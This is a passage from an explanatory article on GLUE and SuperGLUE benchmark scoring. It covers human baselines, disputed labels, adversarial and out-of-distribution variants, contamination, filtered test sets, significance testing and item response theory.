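| CB | average of accuracy and F1 | accuracy and F1, listed separately | 56 |
| MultiRC | average of F1 and exact match | accuracy on individual answers | 4,848 |
| ReCoRD | average of F1 and exact match | F1 and exact match, listed separately | 10,000 |
| WSC | accuracy | accuracy | 104 |

For CB and ReCoRD, a researcher can average the two metrics to get a task score as SuperGLUE does, though on development data. This is impossible for MultiRC because accuracy alone doesn't determine F1 or exact match. The majority-class baseline's F1 of 61.1 implies that about 44% of the suggested answers in the test set are correct. A system that rejects them all would therefore have an accuracy of about 56% but an F1 of 0 and an exact match close to 0.

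The harness also offers a second set of SuperGLUE tasks with T5-style templates. A paper that names only the harness and "RTE" therefore leaves out information needed to reproduce its score.

### Prompted SuperGLUE scores in 2025 and 2026

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, report an average of 86.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, with no solved examples and an instruction to reason step by step. They left out ReCoRD. The scores appear to come from the official test sets, since the 94.5% on WSC matches 138 correct answers out of 146 and no whole number out of the 104 development examples. Averaging the same seven tasks for the older systems gives a closer comparison than their published SuperGLUE scores:

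| System | Labelled examples per task | Average without ReCoRD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 32 in each prompt | 69.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | none | 86.4 |
| T5 (2020) | full training set | 88.6 |

T5's lead over the much newer Gemini comes mostly from CB and WiC. Fine-tuning teaches a model how a particular dataset treats borderline cases, such as how different two uses of a word must be to count as different meanings. A prompted model has to guess, so T5's higher score doesn't mean it understands English better.

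Xu and colleagues describe recasting CB as a yes/no question about entailment, but this can't be the whole procedure. A system that never answers "neutral" has an F1 of 0 for that label, so its average F1 across CB's three labels can't exceed 66.7. Gemini's average F1 was 83.1.

They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 86.3 with an added classification layer but only 71.7 when trained to write out its reasoning before the answer.

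Yang, Li and Lin (2026), in *StructZO*, use prompted versions of GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks to compare memory-efficient fine-tuning methods. They train on 1,024 examples per task, or fewer for small datasets, and evaluate on up to 1,024. They report accuracy for every GLUE and SuperGLUE task, including CB and MultiRC. On CB, Llama 3.1 8B reaches 92.9% accuracy with their method, compared with 73.2% for the best earlier method of the same kind. These figures match 52 and 41 correct answers on the 56 development examples. Only five of those examples are labeled neutral, so a model that never answered "neutral" could still get 51 right.

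## Did scores above the human baseline show better understanding than people have?

Scores above the human baseline did not by themselves show better understanding. Models passed the human estimate on GLUE in 2019 and on SuperGLUE in 2021, each time by half a point or less. Most of the people behind those estimates were online workers who had learned a task from short instructions and at most a few dozen examples. When researchers later tested similar models on data from other sources, people again scored higher.

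### How people scored 87.1 on GLUE

Nangia and Bowman hired online workers for all nine tasks. For training, each worker read brief instructions and labelled 20 examples from the development set, with a button that revealed the correct answers. Workers needed at least 65% to continue, but they could change their answers after seeing the correct ones, so this check mostly excluded people who made no effort. Pay averaged $7.60 an hour for the training and $17 for the main task.

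Five workers then labelled each of 500 random test examples per task (145 for WNLI), and the most common answer counted as the human answer. For STS-B, Nangia and Bowman averaged the five ratings. The table compares the resulting human scores with those of the larger BERT model. Where a task has two metrics, the table gives their average. The last column gives scores for BERT models fine-tuned on at most 500 examples per task.

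| Task | People | BERT | BERT, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 37.2 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 88.1 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 87.4 | 77.4 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 87.1 | 76.3 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 80.7 | 63.3 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 62.4 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 85.7 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 61.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| **Average** | **87.1** | **80.5** | **68.5** |

BERT beat people on MRPC, QQP and QNLI when it was trained on the full training sets. When it was trained on only 500 examples, it trailed them on every task, even though the workers had practised on only 20. This suggests that BERT's lead on QQP comes largely from learning that dataset's labelling rules.

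Nangia and Bowman call their estimate of human performance conservative, and an earlier result on CoLA supports this. The majority vote of five linguistics PhD students scored 71.3 on 200 CoLA sentences, 4.9 points higher than the majority vote of the online workers.

### Where SuperGLUE's 89.8 comes from

The SuperGLUE estimate of human performance combines five studies. Wang and colleagues tested people on BoolQ, CB, COPA and WSC, and took the other four scores from earlier papers. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, gathered details of how each study worked.

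| Task | Test examples people labelled | Hourly pay | Human task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | $23.75 | 89.0 |
| CB | 100 | $23.75 | 97.4 |
| COPA | 100 | $23.75 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | part of the test set | not given | 66.9 |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | $3.60 | 91.5 |
| RTE | 500 | $17 | 93.6 |
| WiC | 300 | not given | 80.0 |
| WSC | 146 | $23.75 | 100.0 |

For their four tasks, Wang and colleagues had workers practise on up to 30 development examples. Only workers who completed at least five of these and scored at or above the median went on to the test examples. For each test example, the majority of five answers counted. This selection was stricter than GLUE's.

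MultiRC and WiC lower the human average a great deal. People average 95.2 on the other six tasks.

The human score on MultiRC covers only part of SuperGLUE's test data for that task, although Declerck and colleagues list it as covering the full set. People and models therefore answered partly different questions.

The human baseline of 80.0 for WiC is the average score of individual annotators, who ranged from 79% to 82%. They were not dictionary editors and had no definitions to consult. A majority vote would probably have scored higher, as it usually does. If five people are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority answer is right 97% of the time. Real gains are smaller because several people tend to get the same hard examples wrong.

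### When models passed the baselines

On 6 June 2019, Microsoft's MT-DNN scored 87.6 on GLUE, compared with 87.1 for people. A new method had raised its score on one task, WNLI, from 65.1, which a model can get by giving the same answer every time, to 89.0. Those 35 extra correct answers out of 146 added 2.7 points to the GLUE average. Without them, MT-DNN would have scored about 84.9, below people. It still trailed people on WNLI by almost seven points.

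XLNet had raised the record to 88.4 by early July. If people had matched BERT on the three tasks where BERT beat them, their average would have been 88.8. So whether XLNet was ahead of people depends on how much practice people should get on tasks such as QQP.

Models first passed SuperGLUE's human baseline at the start of 2021. Microsoft reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter version of its DeBERTa model scored 89.9, compared with 89.8 for people, and that an ensemble scored 90.3. The ensemble led the leaderboard on 6 January. VentureBeat reported at the time that a Google system, T5 + Meena, had also passed the human score.

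A lead of 0.5 points on the average of eight tasks is equivalent to four points on one task. It is also about as large as the uncertainty in the human score. With the formula for the standard error of an accuracy, the human scores have standard errors of 3.1 points on BoolQ, 2.3 on WiC and 1.1 on RTE. Their combined effect on the average is

$$\frac{\sqrt{3.1^2 + 2.3^2 + 1.1^2}}{8} \approx 0.5$$

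The true figure is higher because CB, COPA and MultiRC also add some uncertainty. DeBERTa's result is good evidence that models had roughly matched these workers on these tests, but it is too close to the human baseline to show that models had surpassed them.

Microsoft wrote in its announcement that DeBERTa is "by no means" at the human level, because people can use what they know to solve a new task with little or no demonstration. Samuel Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's creators, told VentureBeat that the benchmark was unlikely to detect much further progress.

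### Were people and models tested on equal terms?

By 2023, the human baseline ranked 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard and eighth on SuperGLUE's. The best systems led by clearer margins on some tasks. On MultiRC, the top five systems had F1 scores between 88.2 and 89.6, compared with 81.8 for people. People still led on COPA, WSC and WiC, and narrowly on the hand-written diagnostic set.

Declerck and colleagues argue that such comparisons put people at a disadvantage. They object mainly that people usually saw only a sample of the test set, the studies counted answers in different ways, some studies paid their annotators badly, and many labels are wrong or debatable. They add that papers often leave out who the annotators were and what instructions they had.

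Testing people on a random sample makes their score less certain but is as likely to raise it as to lower it, whereas poor pay and thin instructions would be expected only to lower it. Declerck and colleagues suggest that the pay of $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD may help explain why systems outscore people on it. This is plausible, but nobody repeated the study with better pay to check.

Some features of the human baseline favoured people. A majority vote of five screened workers is a higher standard than one ordinary reader, and the SuperGLUE team kept only the better half of its trainees. But many leaderboard entries were ensembles, which gain from combining predictions much as a majority vote does.

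The largest inequality was in training. The top systems had learned from up to 393,000 labelled examples of a task, while the workers had learned from a few dozen. This comparison is a fair test of which produces more correct labels, but a poor test of understanding, because part of what the systems learned was each dataset's conventions. For example, Declerck and colleagues cite studies of natural language inference in which BERT did well by relying on cues such as shared words, then fell to chance or below on examples where those cues pointed to the wrong answer.

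They conclude that these scores provide no real evidence of superhuman language ability, and acknowledge that the claim that people are still better would also need a fair test.

### Wrong and disputed labels

If a share *e* of the labels in a two-answer task is wrong, a reader whose answers are truly correct with probability *a*, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, gets a score of

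$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 5% of the test labels are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 95%. A fine-tuned model can score higher if its training labels contain the same kinds of mistake and it learns to repeat them.

Declerck and colleagues found such labels in several SuperGLUE tasks. In one MultiRC question about what affects an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is labeled true but "The object's mass" is labeled false. Another question is about how old an art collector was when he died. The article gives his age as 81, but "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" are labeled true and "81" is labeled false. In a BoolQ example, the labeled answer is that a footballer can be substituted twice, although the passage only says that a team can make several substitutions.

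They looked for problems in tasks where people had scored suspiciously low, not in a random sample, so their examples do not give an error rate. A better estimate comes from BoolQ's creators, who disagreed with 10% of the labels in a sample of 110 and considered about half of those plain mistakes. The best BoolQ score in the 2023 leaderboard table, 92.4%, is slightly above the creators' 90% agreement with the labels. The sample is small, but it suggests that the last few points on BoolQ depend more on agreeing with the annotators than on reading better.

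WiC has a related problem, because the meanings of a word have no sharp boundaries. When 25 participants at a 2022 conference in Copenhagen judged six WiC examples, the majority disagreed with the official label on three. For instance, 18 people thought "picture" had the same meaning in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself", but the two uses are labeled as different. Overall, 52% of the individual answers matched the labels, about what guessing would give. Three of the six examples also appear in the paper's list of problematic ones, so this result does not apply to WiC as a whole.

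#### What happens without the disputed examples

Nangia and Bowman tried removing doubtful examples from GLUE by keeping only those on which all five workers gave the same answer.

| Examples | People | BERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full human sample (people) or test set (BERT) | 87.1 | 80.5 | 6.6 |
| Unanimous examples only | 93.7 | 83.5 | 10.2 |

Both scores rose, which suggests that faulty or ambiguous labels had been lowering both. People's scores rose more, but the filter would favour people even if every label were right, because it selects examples using people's own answers, and a unanimous answer is more likely to be correct than one that three out of five people chose. A fairer method would have experts correct the labels without knowing how anyone had answered, then rescore people and models on the same examples.

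Declerck and colleagues interpret the same data differently. They write that systems scored lower on the unanimous examples in some tasks, which suggests that the systems had learned quirks of the datasets. For BERT, however, only the WNLI score fell, from 65.1 to 59.3. A system that gave every WNLI example the same answer would also score 65.1, so the drop shows only that the unanimous examples have a different mix of labels.

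### AdvGLUE: inputs changed to mislead models

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models still gave the right answer after changes to the text that should not matter to a reader. Its benchmark, AdvGLUE, has 4,978 test examples for SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. Some contain typos, synonyms, reworded sentences or irrelevant additions, and others come from sets of difficult examples that people wrote. Models train on the ordinary GLUE data.

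About two thirds of the examples went through two filters. First, BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models had to mislabel the altered example. Five people then labelled it, and it stayed only if at least four of them chose the original label.

The second filter mattered because many alterations change a sentence's meaning or make it unclear. According to the paper's summary, around 90% of the altered examples were faulty in this way, but its detailed figures suggest a lower share. The automatic checks removed 60–80% of the examples, mostly for misleading too few models or changing too many words. The annotators rejected 50–70% of the examples that reached them.

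These are the averages over the five tasks, with the models' scores on the ordinary versions for comparison:

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA (large) | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 (large) | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT (largest) | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa (large) | 92.7 | 60.9 |

The drops result partly from how the examples were chosen. Three models that each get 90% of ordinary examples right would all score 0 on a test made only of examples that all three get wrong. This is how BERT could score below random guessing on AdvGLUE. The score does not estimate how often a model fails on everyday text with typos in it.

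The examples reveal a real weakness, because they also misled models that had played no part in the selection. One of these, ELECTRA, fell from first place in the table to second-last. Some models with similar GLUE scores were also far apart on AdvGLUE, where the gap between ALBERT and RoBERTa grew from 0.4 points to nine.

Faulty labels probably explain little of the drop, because annotators checked the examples. People's accuracy on the altered examples ranged from 85% to 92% across the five tasks, but these scores are not comparable with the 87.1 for GLUE. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared one annotator's answer with the majority answer of a group of five that included that annotator. Since at least four of the five had to agree, the expected accuracy could not be below 80%. The scores do show that the final examples are clear to most readers.

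### GLUE-X: the same tasks with data from elsewhere

A model can also fail on unaltered text if it comes from a different source than the training data. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained models on eight GLUE tasks, leaving out WNLI, and tested them on 15 other datasets with matching labels. For example, models trained to classify sentiment in SST-2's film reviews had to judge Amazon product reviews. Models trained to match news sentences in MRPC had to identify duplicate questions in QQP, and vice versa.

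All the models scored lower on GLUE-X than on GLUE, and so did people, whom the researchers tested on 1,000 examples from each dataset. The paper compares people's average of 87.1 on GLUE with 80.1 on GLUE-X, but the 87.1 includes WNLI. Without WNLI, people average 85.9 on GLUE, so the drop is about six points instead of seven.

| | GLUE, eight tasks | GLUE-X | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.9 | 80.1 | 5.8 |
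| ELECTRA (large) | 89.2 | 74.6 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 87.8 | 71.6 | 16.2 |
| BERT (large) | 83.3 | 65.8 | 17.5 |

ELECTRA scored about three points above people on GLUE but more than five points below them on GLUE-X. This is the most direct evidence that a score above the human baseline did not carry over to the same kind of task on other datasets.

Part of the drop comes from differences in the data. The rules for counting two questions as duplicates can differ from the rules for two news sentences, so a person or system that has learned one set will misjudge some pairs labeled under the other. The drop in people's scores roughly shows how much harder the new data is. The rest of ELECTRA's drop, around nine points, more likely reflects patterns it learned that worked only on the GLUE data.

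That estimate is rough. The people tested on GLUE-X had degrees in English or doctorates from English-speaking countries, while those tested on GLUE were ordinary online workers. The models' GLUE scores come from the development sets, where QQP's mix of labels gives a higher F1. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also call the human scores on RTE, MRPC and QQP provisional.

Nearly half of the gap between people and ELECTRA comes from one task, grammatical acceptability, on which people scored 59.0 and ELECTRA scored 37.9. ELECTRA scored higher than people on sentiment (94.7 to 92.4) and slightly higher on sentence similarity.

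### Contrast sets: small edits that change the answer

AdvGLUE's alterations are meant to preserve the correct answer, whereas the small edits in a contrast set usually change it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* and applied the method to datasets including BoolQ.

For example, one BoolQ question is whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product. The answer changes from no to yes if an editor replaces "Pepsi" with "Coca-Cola". A system that answers no to both versions gets the original right, but probably without using the passage. An ordinary test set rarely contains both versions, so it usually cannot reveal this problem.

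A lower score on a contrast set can have three causes, which call for different checks:

- The system may be relying on shortcuts. Counting how often it gets every version of an example right is a better test of this than accuracy on single examples. A system with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would get both versions of a pair right 81% of the time.
- The mix of answers may have changed. Always answering yes is right for about 62% of BoolQ's examples, but for exactly half of a set in which every original has one edited partner with the opposite answer.
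- An edit may have made the question unclear or left it with the wrong label. Having people answer the edited examples would show how often this happened.

The Winograd puzzles behind WNLI and WSC work in the same way.

### Had the models already seen the answers?

A benchmark is contaminated if its test examples appear in a model's pretraining text, so that the model can reproduce a memorised answer instead of working it out. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the test set and has accuracy *a* on the rest, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. A model that has memorised a tenth of the test set and gets 80% of the rest right would score 82%. On WSC, a tenth of the test set is only about 15 examples.

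The risk is lower for the four GLUE tasks whose test labels had never been public than for CB, whose test examples are part of the public CommitmentBank. The answers to WSC's test puzzles are also private, but a model's pretraining text may include the fiction the puzzles are based on.

Development sets are the most likely to leak into training data, since anyone can download them with their labels. Most recent papers report development scores, so results for newer models are generally at greater risk from this leakage. Harder versions can also be affected. For example, several of the datasets in GLUE-X are older than GLUE and have been public for years.

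A model can also benefit from having read the source text without the answers. BERT's pretraining text included English Wikipedia, the source of QNLI's sentences. BERT's accuracy on QNLI fell by seven points when it had only 500 training examples, compared with about 24 points on MNLI, and Nangia and Bowman suggest that the shared source partly explains this. Accuracy fell about as little on SST-2, whose film reviews do not come from Wikipedia, so other explanations are possible. Having read the source is a smaller advantage than knowing the labels, and people who had read the same articles would also have it.

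Familiar examples can greatly raise a model's score on other benchmarks. Declerck and colleagues cite a study in which a model called BART answered factual questions from the WebQuestions set from memory. It got 76% right when the test questions and answers also appeared in its training set, but less than 2% when neither did. Memory should matter less in GLUE and SuperGLUE, because their tasks supply the text that a system needs. This evidence does not measure how much contamination raised any particular GLUE or SuperGLUE score.

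### The leaderboards and the tasks in 2026

*GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a page on the benchmark-tracking website CodeSOTA, describes SuperGLUE as effectively retired. The page records no significant new entries since late 2022, when Vega v2, a model with six billion parameters, took first place with 91.3. Google's ST-MoE-32B had scored 91.2 earlier that year. The developers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama do not submit their models. The top score is therefore four years old and does not show how well today's best models would do.

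Even this page's chart of progress on SuperGLUE starts with BERT's GLUE score, 80.5, instead of its SuperGLUE score, 69.0.

Newer tests stop being useful sooner than SuperGLUE did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that models now reach the limit of what a test can measure within months, even when the test was meant to last for years. It also reports that the leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts.

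Researchers still use the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks when their models are small or their study is about training. In 2025 and 2026, they used the tasks to compare compact encoders, LoRA variants and memory-saving fine-tuning methods, and the BabyLM organisers use seven of them. These uses do not depend on the leaderboards, and small models can still improve on the tasks. CodeSOTA also recommends the datasets for teaching.

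Some papers report prompted scores for larger models. Xu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash, given no solved examples, scored 86.4 on seven SuperGLUE tasks, where the human estimate averages 89.5. Google has since released newer models.

Published results on altered GLUE inputs also cover older models than the ones people now use. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports "robustness ratios" for several chatbots on GLUE tasks. These ratios appear to measure how much of a model's performance remains when the input changes. DeepSeek's ratios were between 0.85 and 0.93 when it chose words partly at random, and between 0.76 and 0.81 when it always chose the most probable word. GPT-3.5's were between 0.84 and 0.91 with partly random choice.

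Changing the setting can therefore make the same model look much more or less robust. The ratios are not comparable with the 2021 AdvGLUE scores, which come from fine-tuned models and examples chosen to mislead them. The other models in the paper include GPT-4o (2024) and Llama 2 (2023), so its results do not show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

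## Which comparisons between versions are valid?

Two models' scores are comparable when both models had the same task-specific training, answered the same examples in the same format, and were graded with the same metric. A score on a modified version can therefore be compared with other models' scores on that version. Comparing it with a published score on the full task usually requires the models' answers to individual examples.

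### How far a filtered score can be from the full one

Suppose a filter keeps a share *k* of a test set. A model's accuracy on the full set is a weighted average of its accuracy on the kept examples and its accuracy on the removed ones:

$$A_{\text{full}} = k\,A_{\text{kept}} + (1-k)\,A_{\text{removed}}$$

A filtered evaluation measures only the accuracy on the kept examples. The accuracy on the removed ones could be anything from 0 to 100%, so

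$$k\,A_{\text{kept}} \;\leq\; A_{\text{full}} \;\leq\; k\,A_{\text{kept}} + (1-k)$$

BabyLM's 2023 filter kept 99 of the 277 examples in RTE's development set. A model that gets 69 of those 99 right scores 70% on the filtered set. Its accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 25% (69/277), if it got all 178 removed examples wrong, to 89% (247/277), if it got them all right.

Neither extreme is likely. If the model does at least as well as guessing on the removed examples, the lower limit rises to 57%. The range is then 32 points, which is still wider than the gap between BERT and people on RTE.

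The width of the full range is 1 − *k*, the share of examples the filter removed. For accuracy in BabyLM 2023, that is 2.3 points on CoLA but 81 on MultiRC. The formula does not work for F1 or the Matthews correlation, because neither is an average over examples.

Scores also vary by chance. For a model with 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points on 99 examples, 5 points on 277 and 1.6 points on the 3,000 official test examples. These margins cover the variation expected from new examples of the same kind, but not the effect of the filter. Testing a model on thousands more short texts with familiar words would shrink the margin without showing how the model handles long texts with rare words.

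A random subset is much more informative than a filtered one of the same size, because the untested examples resemble the tested ones. If the 99 RTE examples were a random sample, the accuracy on all 277 would probably be within about 7 points of 70%. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) gives the general rule for the typical error of a random subset, which falls to zero as the subset grows to the full benchmark.

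### How two models can swap places

In this invented case, a test has 1,000 examples and a vocabulary filter keeps 400 of them. Model A was trained mostly on children's stories and model B mostly on news.

| | 400 kept examples | 600 removed examples | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 68% |
| Model B | 75% | 70% | 72% |

Model A leads by five points on the filtered test, and model B leads by four on the full test. Both results are correct. Model A is more accurate on common words, but model B loses less accuracy when rare words appear.

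If A leads by *d* points on the kept examples, B overtakes it on the full test when B's lead on the removed examples is larger than

$$\frac{k}{1-k}\,d$$

With BabyLM's RTE filter, *k*/(1 − *k*) is 99/178, or 0.56. A model that leads by five points on the kept examples therefore loses its overall lead if it trails by more than 2.8 points on the removed ones.

### What it takes to undo a modification

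*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides evaluation into selecting examples, scoring answers and combining the scores. A modified version of GLUE can change any of these steps, as well as the training data or the form in which the model receives the text. Undoing each of these changes requires different information.

| What changed | What a researcher needs to undo it |
|---|---|
| Examples tested | the model's answers to the removed examples |
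| Class balance | its accuracy on each class, if that is the same in both versions |
| Training data | a new fine-tuning run |
| Metric | its answers, or a count of each kind of error |
| Input format | a new run in the other format |
| Set of tasks averaged | its score on every task |

Changes to the metric or the set of tasks are the easiest to undo, because they only require recalculating the scores. Changes to the training data or input format are the hardest, because the model might have given different answers with the original data or format.

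BabyLM's first edition made several of these changes at once, and nobody can separate their effects using only a model's average.

### Running both models on the same version

The most reliable way to compare two models is to run both on the same version of the benchmark, as BabyLM's organisers did with RoBERTa-base. Both models should also have the same fine-tuning data and the same number of attempts at finding good settings.

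The result applies only to the version tested. To claim that a new model beats BERT on RTE itself, a researcher has to run both models on the full task.

### Rescoring saved predictions

Running an old model again may be too expensive, or its weights may be unavailable. If its developers saved its answers, a researcher can instead grade only the answers to the examples that the filter kept. Suppose a published model got 200 of RTE's 277 development examples right, including 75 of the 99 that the filter kept. The score to compare with a filtered result is 75/99, or 76%, rather than the published 72%.

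This makes the test examples identical but doesn't change the models' training data. The published model probably had about three times as many RTE training examples as a model in BabyLM 2023.

Saved predictions exist for some models. BabyLM's organisers required a prediction for every example, and Warstadt and colleagues released the 2023 predictions with the participants' consent. *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) collected predictions on the development sets of six GLUE tasks from 27 fine-tuned BERT-family models and 60 combinations of other models and prompts. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reused these predictions but left out QQP because its file was broken.

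The test labels for most GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks are private, so outsiders can rescore only development results on those tasks. Even with its own predictions, a team cannot calculate its accuracy on a chosen part of the test set. To find out how often leading models agreed on the test examples, Card, Henderson and colleagues (*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, 2020) had to get the predictions of ten models from GLUE's creators.

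### Why one reference model is not enough

A weaker remedy is to run one reference model on both versions and use the difference between its scores to correct another model's score. This would work if every model gained or lost the same amount, but the formula for full accuracy shows that the difference depends on the model:

$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{kept}} = (1-k)\,(A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{kept}})$$

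In the invented example, model A scores 12 points lower on the full test than on the filtered one, but model B scores only three points lower. Estimating B's full-test score by subtracting 12 points from its filtered score would give 63%, which is nine points too low.

Real models also differ in which examples are hard for them. Vivek and colleagues found that a model's confidence in the right answer to one example often predicts its confidence on another, but the patterns they found among BERT-family models carried over poorly to other families. RoBERTa-base's 18-point drop on BabyLM's version of RTE is therefore a weak guide to how much a prompted chatbot's score would drop.

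Better predictions need results from many models. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predict a model's full score from its answers to a small set of questions, using other models' answers to the whole benchmark. Their method outperformed competing methods when it had results from 30 or 50 other models, but performed poorly with very few. One reference model can show that a modification affects scores, and several can give a rough range for the effect.

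### Is the difference larger than chance?

Even on the same version, a small lead may be luck. A comparison is more precise when both models answer the same examples, because a paired test can ignore the examples that both get right or both get wrong. The standard paired test for accuracy is McNemar's test. If *b* is the number of examples that only model A gets right and *c* the number that only model B gets right, the test calculates

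$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the models were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. In these two invented cases, model A gets 200 of RTE's 277 development examples right and model B gets 190.

| | Only A right | Only B right | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that rarely disagree | 15 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Models that often disagree | 35 | 25 | 1.7 |

The lead of 3.6 points is significant in the first case but not in the second, even though the published accuracies would be the same in both cases. A reader with only the two accuracies can't run this test. If the reader treats them as results from unrelated samples, the lead would have to be about 7.6 points to be significant.

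If two models answered different examples, the test can use only the examples both answered. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) measures this overlap as the share of one model's examples that the other also answered. This share is close to 1 on carefully managed leaderboards and close to 0 in everyday use. For a model tested on all of RTE's development set and one tested on BabyLM's filtered version, the test would use the 99 examples they share.

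Card and colleagues mention other tests for models evaluated on different examples, but these tests assume that both sets of examples come from the same distribution. Filtering changes the distribution, so no significance test can separate its effect on the scores from a difference between the models. McNemar's test also treats both models as fixed, so a significant result doesn't show that one training method is better, since another random seed might reverse the order.

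#### How large a gain GLUE can detect

The power of a statistical test is the probability that it detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest gain over the best system of May 2020 that each official GLUE test set could detect with 80% power. They compared these estimates with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

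| Task | Best accuracy | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 94.5 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 92.0 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| RTE | 91.7 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| SST-2 | 97.2 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| MNLI matched | 91.6 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QNLI | 97.5 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The claimed gains on WNLI, MRPC and SST-2 were smaller than the tests could reliably detect. The best system on WNLI had only eight wrong answers left, so a gain of 5.26 points would mean correcting nearly all of them. Card and colleagues suggest researchers consider retiring MRPC and SST-2 for comparing models. They estimate that only 46% of the published comparisons they examined had adequate power.

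Development sets and filtered sets are usually much smaller than test sets. If two systems disagreed at the same rate on both RTE sets, the smallest detectable gain would rise from 1.23 points on the 3,000 test examples to about 4 points on the 277 development examples.

### Putting different examples on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where students often sit different versions of an exam. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) applied it to language systems. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021), Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues used IRT to build a leaderboard that ranks models by estimated skill and to find examples with wrong labels.

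Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, used a version in which the probability that model *i* gets example *j* right is

$$p_{ij} = \gamma_j + \frac{1-\gamma_j}{1 + e^{-\alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *β* is the example's difficulty. The discrimination *α* sets how sharply the example separates weaker models from stronger ones, and *γ* is the chance of guessing the right answer. Suppose *γ* is 0.5, *α* is 1 and a model's ability is 0. The model has a 75% chance of correctly answering an example with difficulty 0, but only a 56% chance with difficulty 2. It would therefore get very different scores on an easy test and a hard one, but its ability under IRT would be the same.

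To apply this to a filtered test, a researcher first estimates the difficulty of every example using the answers of models that were tested on the full set. The researcher then estimates the new model's ability from its answers to the kept examples and uses that estimate to predict its accuracy on the removed ones. Without models that answered both kept and removed examples, the two groups would have no common difficulty scale.

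Vania and colleagues put 29 datasets on one scale, including RTE, MNLI, CB, COPA, WSC, WiC and BoolQ. They used 18 models, each saved at five points during fine-tuning. Where test labels were private, they split the development set in half, which left 28 test examples for CB. MNLI and CB were among the datasets with the least room to distinguish better models.

IRT has two limits when the versions differ by a filter. If it gives each model a single ability and every example favours abler models, the abler model should do better on every example, so IRT cannot reproduce the invented case in which model A wins on common words and model B on rare ones. IRT with several abilities per model could, but only if some of the models used to fit it also struggle with rare words.

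The other limit is that IRT can't account for a change in training data. It can estimate how a model fine-tuned on BabyLM's filtered RTE data would do on the full development set, but not how the same pretrained model would do after fine-tuning on the full training set.

### How well a subset predicts the full score

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 methods of estimating full scores, including two based on IRT. Their 19 benchmarks included the development sets of RTE, MRPC, SST-2, MNLI and QNLI. Each method used a new model's answers to 50 examples and other models' answers to the whole benchmark. In one experiment, the new models were chosen at random from the same pool as the other models. In the second, the new models came from the top 30% and the other models from the bottom half.

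The table gives the average error in points for five of the methods.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| IRT combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample adjusted with predicted answers | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression gave the second-best results for similar models but was badly wrong for stronger ones, because it had been trained only on weak models. The plain average does not depend on other models, so its error barely changed. The IRT methods lost their advantage over the plain average when the new models were stronger.

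These results support using IRT cautiously, and only with reference models similar to the new one. The errors are probably larger for a filtered version of GLUE, because the subsets in the experiments were either random or chosen to predict the full score well, whereas a vocabulary filter removes one kind of example. BabyLM models are also weaker than most published models, a case that Zhang and colleagues did not test.

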